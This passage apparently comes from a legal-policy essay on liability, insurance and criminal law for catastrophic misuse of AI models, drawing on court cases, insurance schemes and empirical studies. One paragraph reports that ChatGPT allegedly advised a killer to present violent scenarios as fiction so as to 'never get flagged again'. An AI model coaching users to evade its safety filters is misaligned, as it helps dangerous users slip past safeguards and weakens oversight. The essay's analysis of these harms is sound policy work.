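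The clinical trial example omits a step in the formula. The award in the example equals the expected catastrophic harm, which is enough only if the smaller harm was certain to happen. If the smaller harm had a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the company would expect to pay only a hundredth of what it should. Weil also suggests estimating CT by adding up the harm that the system has actually done, which would repeat the error.

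### The constitutional limit

The Constitution's guarantee of due process limits punitive damages. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court rejected a punitive award of $145 million against an insurer that had mistreated a customer, because the compensatory damages were only $1 million. The court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages will survive, and that where compensatory damages are already substantial, an equal punitive award may be the limit. Utah's highest court had justified the award partly by citing testimony that State Farm would be punished in at most one case in 50,000. The Supreme Court rejected the award despite this argument, which is close to Weil's.

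Weil's clinical trial award is 200 times the compensation, and the $116 billion award is about 446 times the compensation. If a court allowed an award of nine times the compensation, the developer in the pathogen example would pay $2.34 billion in the smaller case. Its expected cost would be $23.4 million a year, about 2 percent of the missing $1.16 billion. If the court allowed only an award equal to the compensation, the expected cost would be $2.6 million a year.

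Judges compare punitive damages with the fines for similar conduct, and California's maximum fine for breaking SB 53 is $1 million per violation. They also consider how reprehensible the conduct was, which would help the families if the developer had ignored its own test results.

An even bigger obstacle is *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), a case brought by a smoker's widow. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not part of the lawsuit. Judges can consider potential harm, but only to the plaintiff. Danger to the public can show that the conduct was especially bad, but a jury can't add damages to punish the company directly for that danger. Weil's award would punish the company for endangering a million people who were never hurt and are not part of the lawsuit.

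Most states also require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, so ordinary negligence isn't enough. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that dropping this requirement and counting unrealised risks are "both big asks" for judges, and expects such a reform to come from legislators. A legislature could drop the malice requirement, but constitutional limits on punitive damages would still apply.

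A civil penalty, payable to the state, for exposing the public to an uninsurable risk might work better. A published schedule of penalties would answer the Supreme Court's objections about lack of notice and unguided juries, and the 20 families would not receive $5.8 billion each. But the Constitution also forbids excessive fines, and a company facing a $116 billion fine would invoke that rule.

### Estimating the risk

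If a jury puts the yearly chance of the catastrophe at 1 in 1 million instead of 1 in 10,000, the right award falls from $116 billion to $1.16 billion. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. For each, they would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that it would happen if the model were capable. Adding up the expected harms gives a minimum for N, since the list may be incomplete.

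Evaluators can measure a model's capabilities, but the risk of catastrophic misuse also depends on how many people want to kill a million others, have a laboratory and would get past the safeguards. A developer's testers know little about that. Intelligence agencies know more but would be reluctant to testify.

Weil replies that every policy on AI risk, including a regulator's, depends on some estimate of this kind, and that a jury has an advantage because it has seen how the system failed. He is right about the first point, but the second is weaker than it looks. Under his own method, evaluators shouldn't raise their estimates just because the accident happened. N has to reflect what a reasonable developer would have believed when it released the model, so the accident can help the jury identify which risks to examine but can't show how large they were.

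### Whether misuse gives a warning

Weil's plan depends on smaller cases coming first. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that if developers and their insurers think such cases are unlikely, the plan won't deter them from creating the larger risk. In the pathogen example, the plan fails if the chance of a smaller attack is below about 1 in 1,200 a year, because the award needed would then exceed $1.4 trillion and the developer would be judgment-proof in the smaller case too.

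The mass shootings in Florida and British Columbia are compensable cases of alleged misuse, but they are poor warnings of a pathogen attack. Calling the police about a user who describes gun violence does little to stop someone who asks careful questions about viruses, so the elasticity is low and so is the award. A botched biological attack would be a much better warning. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo gave both kinds of warning before its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. Its nerve gas killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994, and their families would have had a claim. But when it sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993, the strain was harmless and nobody died, so there would have been no victims to sue for.

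Misuse may produce warnings when many amateurs try and most fail visibly. But if a single capable group fails privately until it succeeds, there is no warning, and the developer would pay nothing in advance for the risk that group poses.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could put a price on the risk before an accident, but a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it. In the example, full cover would cost $1.3 billion a year before the insurer's costs and profit, and $1.16 billion of that would pay for losses the developer would never have had to pay itself.

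Weil would therefore make insurance compulsory and require more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a model unless it found an affordable policy or persuaded its investors to put up enough capital to self-insure. The decision would then also involve the insurer, which would be more cautious. This matters most when the developer's managers underestimate the danger.

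An insurer can influence a developer by charging more for a riskier model, by inspecting safeguards and requiring better ones, and by excluding some risks from the policy or refusing to pay if the developer switches a filter off. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, also expects insurers to model how catastrophes might happen and to lobby for stricter regulation, since they would pay for the accidents that lax rules allow.

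In Shavell's model, compulsory full liability insurance leads companies to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe that care and adjust premiums to it. If insurers can't, the insured company takes no care, because its premium stays the same whatever it does and the insurer pays for any accident. An electric utility with $200 million of its own and a $1 billion policy might then skip inspections and staff training that it would have paid for if its own money had been at risk.

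An insurer can easily check whether a developer runs a biology filter, but not how seriously managers treat a warning from their safety team, which is the alleged failure in the Tumbler Ridge suits. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reached a similar conclusion and added that such requirements can keep out firms with few assets whose activities would have been worthwhile.

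For the richest developers, compulsory insurance would also add little to the money available to victims. A $50 billion policy would raise it from $1.4 trillion to $1.45 trillion. For the developer worth $5 billion, the same policy would raise it elevenfold, to $55 billion.

### What insurers offer

Insurers don't sell enough cover for a large mandate to work. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reported in October 2026 that the largest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover. The head of Testudo, a British insurer of AI risks, said that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, which would compensate fewer than four deaths at $13 million each. Testudo has an interest in describing a gap that it hopes to fill, but Anthropic, a potential customer, also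 warns of limited cover. In the documents for its planned share sale, it says that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity for a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. It also lists misuse by third parties among the exposures that existing policies may not cover.

Ordinary policies are also becoming narrower. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes standard clauses from Verisk, whose wording many American insurers adopt. Under one clause, a company's general liability policy no longer covers bodily injury or property damage arising from generative AI. Another does the same for injuries caused by the company's products. If a business's chatbot helped a killer, its policy might therefore not cover the deaths. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as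 Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in August that insurers appeared to be preparing for more exclusions.

Some insurers are instead adding AI coverage. Specialist AI policies emerged in 2025, and Cowbell will sell one to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Cowbell's policy can cover bodily injury, but it is meant for AI agents that exceed their authority or produce unsafe output, so it suits accidents better than a customer's planned attack.

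Insurers often test a system before covering it, which amounts to an audit. But a strict insurance mandate today would mostly work as a ban on developers that couldn't self-insure. Weil would accept that result for a dangerous model. By contrast, Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the government to help build an insurance market that speeds up the use of AI.

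### The nuclear precedent

Congress faced a similar shortage in the 1950s, when insurers would cover only a small part of the damage a reactor accident might cause. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy the private insurance available, added a government guarantee above it and capped total liability. Congress later replaced most of the guarantee with an industry pool. Each site now carries $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. The insurance and contributions together come to about $16 billion, and Congress would decide what to do about any further loss. After a serious accident, operators can't avoid liability by proving that they were careful.

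Trout recommends adapting this for AI. Developers would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, and nobody else would be liable for them. Liability would be capped, and insurance up to the cap would be compulsory. Like Weil's punitive damages, the rule would apply to near misses.

Some of this would work well against misuse. Victims would know whom to sue, and the developer could not shift liability to an intermediary. A pool would also give developers a reason to watch one another, which is useful when attackers can switch models. But the pool would be small, because America has only a few frontier developers to share the cost, compared with more than 90 reactors.

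It would be harder to decide when the scheme applies to AI than to nuclear accidents, because no instrument can measure a chatbot's contribution to a murder the way instruments detect a release of radiation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident". If somebody alters a published model and runs it at home, no company operates it, and its developer would dispute every claim.

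The liability cap is the worst part of the Price-Anderson Act to copy. If Congress limited a developer's liability to the nuclear industry's $16 billion, the expected liability of the trillion-dollar developer in the example would fall from $140 million a year to $1.6 million. The utilities of 1957 were much smaller, and compulsory insurance may well have made some of them responsible for more damage than their own assets could cover. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) credits the nuclear cap with ensuring quick compensation but points out that it doesn't limit the harm. Weil adds that Price-Anderson could tolerate a cap because regulators knew how to make reactors safe, whereas nobody knows how to write rules that would make the most capable AI systems safe.

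Price-Anderson covers some deliberate attacks, including sabotage and terrorism, but not acts of war. But a saboteur has to attack the nuclear plant, where the operator controls the gates and employs armed guards, whereas someone who misuses an AI model can attack victims elsewhere without going near the developer's premises.

Terrorism insurance is a closer match in this respect. After the September 11 attacks, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Insurers must offer terrorism cover, and the government pays 80 percent of insured losses above certain thresholds, up to a yearly limit of $100 billion for the whole program. The government charges no premium in advance, so the backstop gives nobody a reason to prevent an attack. The act lets insurers keep their usual exclusions for biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological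 harm, so many policies would pay nothing after a pathogen release.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recommends borrowing a different part of the act, its provisions on identifying threats. Insurers of frontier AI, perhaps with government help, would have to search systematically for new dangers. This seems the most useful part for dealing with misuse, because insurers know little about potential attackers, and the agencies that know more could tell them which attackers to prepare for.

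### Replace liability or repair it

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law should mainly fill gaps until regulation of frontier AI arrives, partly because it can't deal adequately with very large harms. A regulator that can stop a release can do so whether or not the developer could pay $13 trillion in damages. But as Shavell noted in 1986, a company that obeys safety rules still doesn't pay for the risk that remains, so it may continue an activity that isn't worth that risk.

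Mark Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off if the added safety is worth less to them than the sharp rise in the cost of insuring against injury. This is persuasive for customers, who pay for a developer's insurance through its prices, but less so for bystanders who would die in a pathogen release, many of whom buy nothing from the developer.

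Weil would repair liability instead. He argues that regulators can require established precautions but can't easily make a company look for new ones, whereas a developer that expected to pay for every harm would look for them. In February 2026 he still wanted strict liability, scaled insurance and punitive damages, according to Harvard College (2026). But he concedes that liability can't handle developers with no assets in the country where the harm occurs, and that a developer may be unable to keep out a foreign state's hackers however much it would owe. He accepts some direct regulation to address the hacking threat.

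For deliberate mass killing, the case for regulation is stronger. Weil's proposal works only if a smaller attack comes first, a jury can estimate the risk of a larger one, and the Supreme Court allows punitive awards hundreds of times the compensation. A legislature can require a safeguard without any of these. Compulsory insurance is worth adding where insurers can check the safeguards, as long as any cap on liability is high enough not to weaken the incentives of developers who could pay more.

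For attacks that kill hundreds or thousands, ordinary liability can still deter the largest developers, because they could pay the damages. Smaller developers could not, and SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws exempt those with revenue of $500 million or less from their main duties. A company worth $5 billion with little revenue could release a model capable of helping with a weapon, and neither the threat of damages nor the duty to publish a safety plan would restrain it much.

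## Whether liability changes what companies do

The calculations so far assume that a company spends more on safety when it expects to pay for the harm. Nobody can test this on catastrophic misuse, because no AI-assisted attack on that scale has happened. Researchers have tested it on bars, gun dealers and medical device makers. OpenAI's conduct since the Tumbler Ridge shooting offers early but unclear evidence of how an AI company responds to similar pressure.

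### Bars that serve drunk drivers

Under what lawyers call dram shop liability, most American states let victims of a drunk driver sue the bar that served him if he was underage or the staff knew or should have known he was already drunk. The bar pays for something a customer did after he left, much as a developer would pay for a user's attack.

Rammohan, Hahn and colleagues, in *Effects of Dram Shop Liability and Enhanced Overservice Law Enforcement Initiatives*, reviewed 11 studies of these laws. Ten compared American states using statistical models that also estimated the effects of other policies. Six of the 11 measured alcohol-related road deaths, and their median estimate was that liability reduced them by 6.4 percent, with a range of 3.7 to 11.3 percent. In a state with 500 such deaths a year, the median estimate would mean 32 fewer.

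The remaining study looked at Texas, where families sued bars in 1983 and 1984 and the alcohol trade press covered both cases. Single-vehicle crashes at night fell by 6.6 percent after the first suit, compared with the other 47 contiguous states, and by a further 5.3 percent after the second. Both estimates are uncertain, and the true effect could be as small as half a percent. The Texas Supreme Court did not recognise such claims until 1987, so the bars seem to have responded to lawsuits whose outcome nobody could predict. AI developers now face similar legal uncertainty.

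The 11 studies are weaker evidence than 11 independent studies would be, because many cover the same states and years. Most also predate the late 1990s, when states began capping damages and requiring stronger proof. They mostly counted deaths, so they don't show what bartenders did differently. The two studies that surveyed people about binge drinking found only small declines, which could have been due to chance. Insurance might weaken the effect, but Rammohan and colleagues found no evidence on whether it does.

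Like a chatbot company, a bar deals with its customers directly and can refuse to serve them. But a drunk man who can't get another drink may go home, while someone planning a massacre may try another model. Drunk driving also killed about 13,000 Americans a year at the time of the review, so bar owners had regular reminders of what they might be sued for. The bar studies are good evidence that liability for a customer's conduct can change a business when the harm is common, but much weaker evidence about a harm that has never happened.

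### Gun dealers and gun makers

Gun sales are a closer analogy to deliberate misuse. According to Webster (2003), about 1 percent of licensed dealers sell most of the guns that police recover in crimes. Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli (2006) reported in *Effects of a Gun Dealer's Change in Sales Practices* that a single Milwaukee shop once sold more than half of the guns that police in the city took from criminals soon after their sale. Pressure on a few sellers could therefore have a large effect.

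In November 1998, undercover police in Chicago caught blatantly illegal sales by many of the dozen dealers who sold the most crime guns. Chicago, Detroit and Gary, Indiana, all used stings and lawsuits against suspect dealers in this period. In *Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers*, Webster, Bulzacchelli and colleagues (2006) counted the guns that police recovered in crimes within a year of retail sale, a sign that somebody had bought them for criminal use. The flow of such guns fell abruptly in Chicago, by 46.4 percent (the plausible range is 30.5 to 58.6 percent), and gradually in Detroit. It did not change significantly in Gary or the comparison cities.

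The fall in Chicago is several times larger than anything in the bar studies, but it isn't clear how much of it the lawsuits caused. Federal agents investigated the Chicago dealers and prosecutors charged several of them, so dealers who cleaned up their sales may have feared prison or losing their licences more than damages. The study also measured new guns, not shootings, and criminals who can't get new guns may find old ones.

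Congress then passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which bars most civil claims against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their products. Victims can still sue a seller who supplied a gun to someone likely to misuse it, or a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and so caused the harm. They can also sue over a defective gun, but if the shooter fired it deliberately and criminally, the act treats his crime as the only proximate cause. A clause like that in an AI law would end almost every claim over a user's attack. The act does require licensed dealers to supply a lock or other safety device with most handguns they sell. But gun makers are protected without having to publish a safety plan, whereas Illinois's SB 3444 would have required AI developers to publish one to get protection.

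The best-known case under the marketing exception arose from the December 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, where a gunman killed 20 children and six adults with a Bushmaster rifle, a brand Remington owned. Families of nine victims argued that Remington had broken the state's unfair trade law by advertising the rifle to civilians as a weapon for combat missions. Connecticut's highest court let that claim proceed in 2019, and in February 2022 the families settled for $73 million.

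The Remington settlement is weak evidence that liability changes what companies do. Remington had gone bankrupt and sold its businesses in 2020, and its insurers paid the settlement, so the payment could not change the company's behavior. It may have worried other gun makers and their insurers, but the settlement alone doesn't show that any of them changed their advertising. The effect of the 2005 act is also hard to isolate. The bar studies could compare states with and without liability, but Congress protected gun companies in every state on the same day, a year after the federal ban on assault weapons expired, which could also explain later changes in the industry.

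### What liability cost the makers of implants

The best evidence that liability can do damage comes from lawsuits over jaw implants. In the 1980s, Vitek made the leading jaw implant in the United States, using about five cents' worth of DuPont polymer in each device. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in 1990. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which could pay. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million, compared with the few thousand dollars in total revenue it had received from the implants.

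DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, facing suits over silicone breast implants, did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to the others. American firms lost ground to foreign firms, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers, so a shortage of materials explains the fall better than public fear of implants does. The journal version, Galasso and Luo (2022), also reports a large negative effect on implants and no significant effect on patents for polymers.

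In their model, a supplier leaves a market instead of raising its price when the expected cost of lawsuits per unit is higher than the most any customer would pay. An AI developer could face the same choice. Suppose it earns $5 million a year from virology laboratories, and serving them adds $8 million a year to its expected liability. Unless the laboratories will pay at least $3 million more a year, the developer stops serving them, even if their research is worth $100 million a year to everyone else.

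In 1998, Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting recovered over the following years. Galasso and Luo estimated the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but they did not subtract the value of injuries avoided.

Companies sued over their own main products behave differently. Galasso and Luo (*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, 2024) followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020, 16 of which faced large groups of lawsuits. Defendants introduced about 40 percent fewer new products in the categories under litigation, but only while the suits lasted, typically about seven years. Their patenting did not slow, and the devices they introduced afterwards had fewer and less severe reported problems.

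The difference is probably how much each company had at stake. DuPont could give up implants at little loss, while a device maker had to fix its devices or leave its own business. A developer of general AI models is in both positions. Lawsuits will not make it withdraw its chatbot, so it has reason to make the chatbot safer, but they may well lead it to stop serving a few thousand biologists.

### What OpenAI changed after Tumbler Ridge

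The shooting took place on 10 February 2026. By the end of the month, OpenAI had promised to improve how it refers users to the police and how it detects banned users who come back. In April it told Global News that it had strengthened both, along with ChatGPT's responses to people in distress, and had described the changes to Canadian officials. The two main changes match the two failures the families allege, since nobody called the police and the killer opened a second account.

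The lawsuits themselves probably did not prompt the February promise, which came at most 18 days after the shooting, when families had hardly had time to sue. OpenAI's lawyers surely expected suits, and liability is supposed to work through the fear of being sued. But the company also faced public anger over its silence, the prospect of new Canadian rules, and its own staff's reaction to the eight deaths. Each of these would have pushed it towards the same changes at the same time.

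Researchers studying bars' liability could look at states that had none, but we can't observe how OpenAI would have responded to the same shooting without the threat of a lawsuit. Anthropic, which is not a defendant in the Tumbler Ridge cases, has also had conversations reach the police this year. This is consistent with AI companies fearing lawsuits, but also with their being horrified by the shooting. The families might learn more if they obtain OpenAI's internal messages from February.

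It is also unclear how much the changes achieved. Mother Jones reported in September, according to Global News, that ChatGPT had advised the killer to present violent scenarios as fiction and leave out real places in order to "never get flagged again". Better referrals will miss a user who has learned to avoid being flagged. The safeguards OpenAI listed in April did not include one to stop its chatbot from teaching people to evade its filter.

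### How jurors divide the blame

If one of these cases reaches a jury, the jurors may have to assign each party a percentage of the fault, which can determine how much the developer pays. In an experiment published in November 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues recruited 199 Americans online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to act as jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases. In one of the four, an AI agent asked to fix a slow website deleted a neighbour's business records. In another, a scammer used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping.

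The participants divided the fault three times:

1. among the victim, the user, the company behind the AI system, and the system itself;
2. again, after learning that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault;
3. once more, after learning how their percentages would turn into money, with a calculator on the screen showing the amounts.

Of the 190 participants whose answers passed a comprehension check in both cases, 69 (36 percent) blamed the AI system in at least one. When the AI was removed as a party to blame, at least some of its share went to the victim or the user, rather than all of it to the company that built the system, in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73 percent). Part of this is arithmetic, because removing one party raises everybody else's share. But in 26 of 95 verdicts (27 percent), the victim or the user received more than a proportional increase.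 One participant first gave the victim 10 percent of the blame, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. After the AI was removed, the company's share fell to 30.

The shares matter most under proportionate liability, where each defendant owes only its own percentage. Suppose a jury in a $10 million case assigns 30 percent of the blame to the company, 50 percent to a user with no money, and 20 percent to the AI. If the AI's share passes to the company, the company owes $5 million. If the jurors instead rescale the company's and user's shares to total 100 percent, the company owes $3.75 million and the user owes the rest. Under joint and several liability, the victim could collect the whole $10 million from the company either way.

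Nguyen and colleagues concluded that legislators could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly liable without much risk of a commonly feared side effect, that jurors who understand the rule will invent a little fault for a rich defendant. They tested joint liability and three other rules with a similar all-or-nothing threshold. Only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed a threshold after participants learned the rule, compared with 3 of 131 among those who learned only proportional rules. Together, the four rules moved verdicts towards the victim by 3.9 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 7.6.

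That conclusion is reasonable but uncertain. The estimated effect of joint liability alone was 0.6 points, but the data don't rule out an effect of 7.5. Participants also decided alone, without knowing who could pay, whereas real jurors deliberate together and will know that OpenAI is rich.

The larger problem for catastrophic misuse is that the proposal covers only unintentional conduct. In all four cases the victim, the user and the company meant no harm, and participants could not assign blame to the one criminal, the kidnapping scammer. A jury would presumably put most of the blame for a massacre on the killer, which would badly weaken the incentive for developers under proportionate liability. The hypothetical safeguard from earlier, which costs $20 million a year and prevents $50 million of expected harm, would then be worth buying only if jurors put at least 40 percent of the blame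 on the developer, even assuming the developer loses every case. Under joint liability, any share above zero would make it worth buying.

Under the Restatement's volume on dividing liability, a defendant who fails to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong owes the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. Florida's Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), where a man was shot in a Walmart car park. The court did not let the negligent businesses reduce what they owed by assigning some of the fault to the gunman. If the families of the Florida State University victims prove that OpenAI was negligent, they may be able to collect all their damages from it.

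### Side effects that critics expect

Critics of liability fear that it will discourage companies from testing their models, as SB 3444's recklessness requirement might. Negligence law partly addresses this concern because developers can be liable for risks they should have known about, and California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. Medical device companies that were sued also appear to have put more resources into safety technology. But this evidence may not carry over to AI, because the Food and Drug Administration collects reports of device problems whether or not manufacturers want it to, and AI developers have no comparable regulator.

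American law already tries to avoid punishing companies for learning from an accident. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove that the defendant was careless before it. OpenAI could therefore change its referral policy in February without giving the families evidence that it had been careless. The rule doesn't cover tests that a company ran before the injury. Most states protect hospitals' internal reviews of medical errors from use in lawsuits. A legislature could do the same for AI safety tests, but victims would lose some of the best evidence they could have.

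The fear that developers will refuse too much has better support, because DuPont did roughly that. DuPont won in court, so a developer might stop serving biologists even if no judge ever held it responsible for an attack. Anthropic's restrictions on biology queries could be an early case, but the company has its own reasons to worry about pathogens, and nobody has shown that lawsuits prompted the restrictions. A narrow exemption like the one Congress gave to material suppliers might help, for instance by protecting a developer that serves a laboratory whose identity and safety procedures it has checked.

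Liability also gives companies a reason to hide problems. OpenAI spent months trying to keep the Tumbler Ridge chats sealed. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA kept a separate, non-public database of problem reports on about 100 categories of medical device. Galasso and Luo (2024) found that whether such reports were public significantly affected the likelihood of litigation, probably because lawyers rarely sue over problems they don't know about.

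Once a suit begins, however, it can force a company to disclose information it would rather keep private, as OpenAI found when the judge rejected most of its requests. A defendant that fears disclosure can settle early, as Character Technologies did after losing its first motion in *Garcia*. Whether the public then learns anything depends largely on the victims. The Sandy Hook families, for example, insisted on the right to publish Remington's internal documents as part of their settlement.

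## Criminal penalties for users and accomplices

The threat of damages does little to deter a user who is planning a massacre, so the law relies on prosecuting him. American prosecutors don't need a new statute for this, because the federal laws on weapons and terrorism apply whether he learned his method from a chatbot, a library or a friend.

### What federal law punishes before an attack

Most federal crimes are in Title 18 of the U.S. Code. The table lists the most relevant offences but omits technical conditions such as a link to interstate commerce.

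| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum sentence | What a request to a chatbot could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons (section 175) | The defendant knowingly developed, acquired or possessed a germ, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, or attempted, threatened or conspired to do so | Life | Evidence of his purpose; rarely an attempt by itself |
| Chemical weapons (section 229) | He knowingly made, acquired, possessed, used or threatened to use one, helped somebody else to, or attempted or conspired to | Any number of years; death if somebody dies | Evidence of his purpose; rarely an attempt by itself |
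| Weapons of mass destruction (section 2332a) | He used one without lawful authority, or threatened, attempted or conspired to | Life; death if somebody dies | Evidence of his purpose; rarely an attempt by itself |
| Teaching weapon-making (section 842(p)) | He taught or distributed instructions, either intending them for a violent federal crime or knowing that the recipient planned one | 20 years | No offence by the person who asks |
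| Material support for terrorism (section 2339A) | He gave money, training, expert advice or other help, knowing or intending that it would serve a listed terrorist crime, or attempted or conspired to | 15 years; life if somebody dies | Evidence of what a helper knew; possibly a step, if he was collecting instructions for the attacker |
| Computer intrusion (section 1030) | He deliberately damaged a computer without authorisation, or attempted or conspired to | 10 years for a serious first offence; life if he causes or tries to cause a death | Possibly the crime itself, if he orders an AI agent to attack |

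Section 175 also has a lesser offence that doesn't require prosecutors to prove a plan. Someone who knowingly possesses a germ or toxin of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies faces up to ten years in prison.

The legal definition of "weapon of mass destruction" includes ordinary bombs and grenades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). Two teenagers accused of an ISIS-inspired bombing attempt in New York in March 2026 therefore face possible life sentences on charges of attempting and conspiring to use such a weapon (JNS, *Unsealed indictment details ISIS-inspired NYC bomb plot*). The criminal law on users thus covers conventional bombs, although SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out help with them.

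The Supreme Court has read the chemical weapons statute more narrowly than its wording. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a woman had spread irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn. The Court held that Congress had not meant to turn a local assault like this into a chemical weapons crime. The statute would still cover an attack on a crowd.

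Section 842(p) is the federal law that comes closest to banning dangerous answers. Within hours of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet. The Senate soon approved a ban on distributing such instructions for criminal purposes, but negotiators dropped it from the final bill and asked the Justice Department to study the free-speech question first. The department concluded that such a law could comply with the First Amendment, and Congress passed Section 842(p) in 1999.

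The ban applies to the person who teaches, so a user doesn't break it by asking for weapon instructions. A chatbot can't be guilty because it is not a legal person. Somebody who strips the safeguards from a published model and advertises it to would-be bombers could well be guilty, since he intends his customers to use its instructions. Companies can be guilty too, but a developer that doesn't want its model to help bombers is guilty only if it knows what a particular user is planning.

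### Whether asking a chatbot is a crime

An attempt requires an intention to commit the crime and a "substantial step" towards it. Courts generally treat gathering information as preparation, which doesn't count as an attempt. In *United States v. Gladish* (2008), an appeals court reversed the attempt conviction of a man who had sent explicit messages to an officer posing as a 14-year-old girl, because he had made no arrangements to meet her. By the same reasoning, a user who asks how to grow a pathogen and then does nothing more has probably not attempted to make a weapon. If he then orders equipment, his questions are strong evidence of what the equipment was for.

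Conspiracy law doesn't cover a lone plotter who confides only in a chatbot. Conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people, and a chatbot can't agree to a crime in the legal sense. Courts have likewise refused to count an undercover agent as the second person, because the agent doesn't really agree. Two friends who plan an attack in a shared chat do conspire, and their messages help to prove it.

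With threats, the words themselves can be the crime. Florida makes it a felony to write a threat to kill and send it in any way that lets another person view it. That description would fit the case of a Florida man who pleaded guilty in August after telling ChatGPT about killing his ex-girlfriend. A defendant might argue that he thought he was talking to a machine. That could help him under the recklessness test in *Counterman v. Colorado*, because it is harder to be reckless about an audience one doesn't expect.

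Users take on more criminal risk by telling an AI agent to act than by asking a chatbot to explain. If a user told an agent to break into a hospital network, prosecutors could charge an attempt even if the hospital's defences held, because the user intended the attack and started it. Asking a chatbot how hospital networks work is only preparation.

Chat logs are also useful as ordinary evidence. Prosecutors already rely on written plans, such as the notebook that agents found in the New York case. In North Carolina, notes from an 18-year-old's home helped prosecutors charge him with attempting to support ISIS before he could carry out the New Year's Eve attack he had allegedly planned, according to High Country Press' *FBI Disrupts Alleged New Year's Eve Attack*. A chat log may reveal more than a notebook because it has dates and follow-up questions, but people also ask chatbots questions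 out of idle curiosity or to write fiction. Without a purchase, a target or a statement of intent, prosecutors probably could not convict anybody for asking the questions about measles that ChatGPT answered.

British law can punish a user earlier. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist or, since 2019, to view it online. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendant planned an attack, though a reasonable excuse, such as research or journalism, is a defence. The information has to be of practical use to a terrorist, so a street map doesn't count. A user who obtained and saved a workable attack plan from a chatbot could be guilty in Britain even if the same conduct was not a federal crime in the United States. The offence can also catch curious teenagers who would never have hurt anybody,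 and the First Amendment would probably block an American version.

### Accomplices

American law treats anyone who intentionally helps with a federal crime as if they had committed it. Material support laws also cover people who know what their help is for, even if they don't share the attacker's aims.

In May 2025, Guy Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and died in the explosion. Investigators found that he had asked an AI chat program about explosives. Prosecutors charged Daniel Park under section 2339A, alleging that he had sent Bartkus chemicals for the bomb. Park died in custody before any trial.

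An AI agent could also recruit people who don't know they are helping with a crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers a platform where agents hire people for physical errands. A courier who unknowingly delivers part of a weapon is not guilty, because he lacks criminal intent. Krook worries that nobody may be responsible if the agent went beyond lawful instructions. In deliberate misuse, somebody did intend the crime, so the practical problem is finding that person, especially if they used the platform anonymously.

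### Prosecutions so far

Prosecutors have used AI records mostly to show what a defendant was thinking. Phoenix Ikner, accused of the Florida State University shooting, faces two counts of first-degree murder and several of attempted murder, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. State Attorney Jack Campbell said investigators often learn from people's exchanges with AI "what they were doing, what they were thinking", according to WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*. OpenAI found the account and passed it to police only after the shooting.

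In August 2026, police in Massachusetts arrested a 17-year-old who had allegedly used ChatGPT to plan the murder of his family (Charles 2026, *17-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Plot Family Massacre in Massachusetts*).

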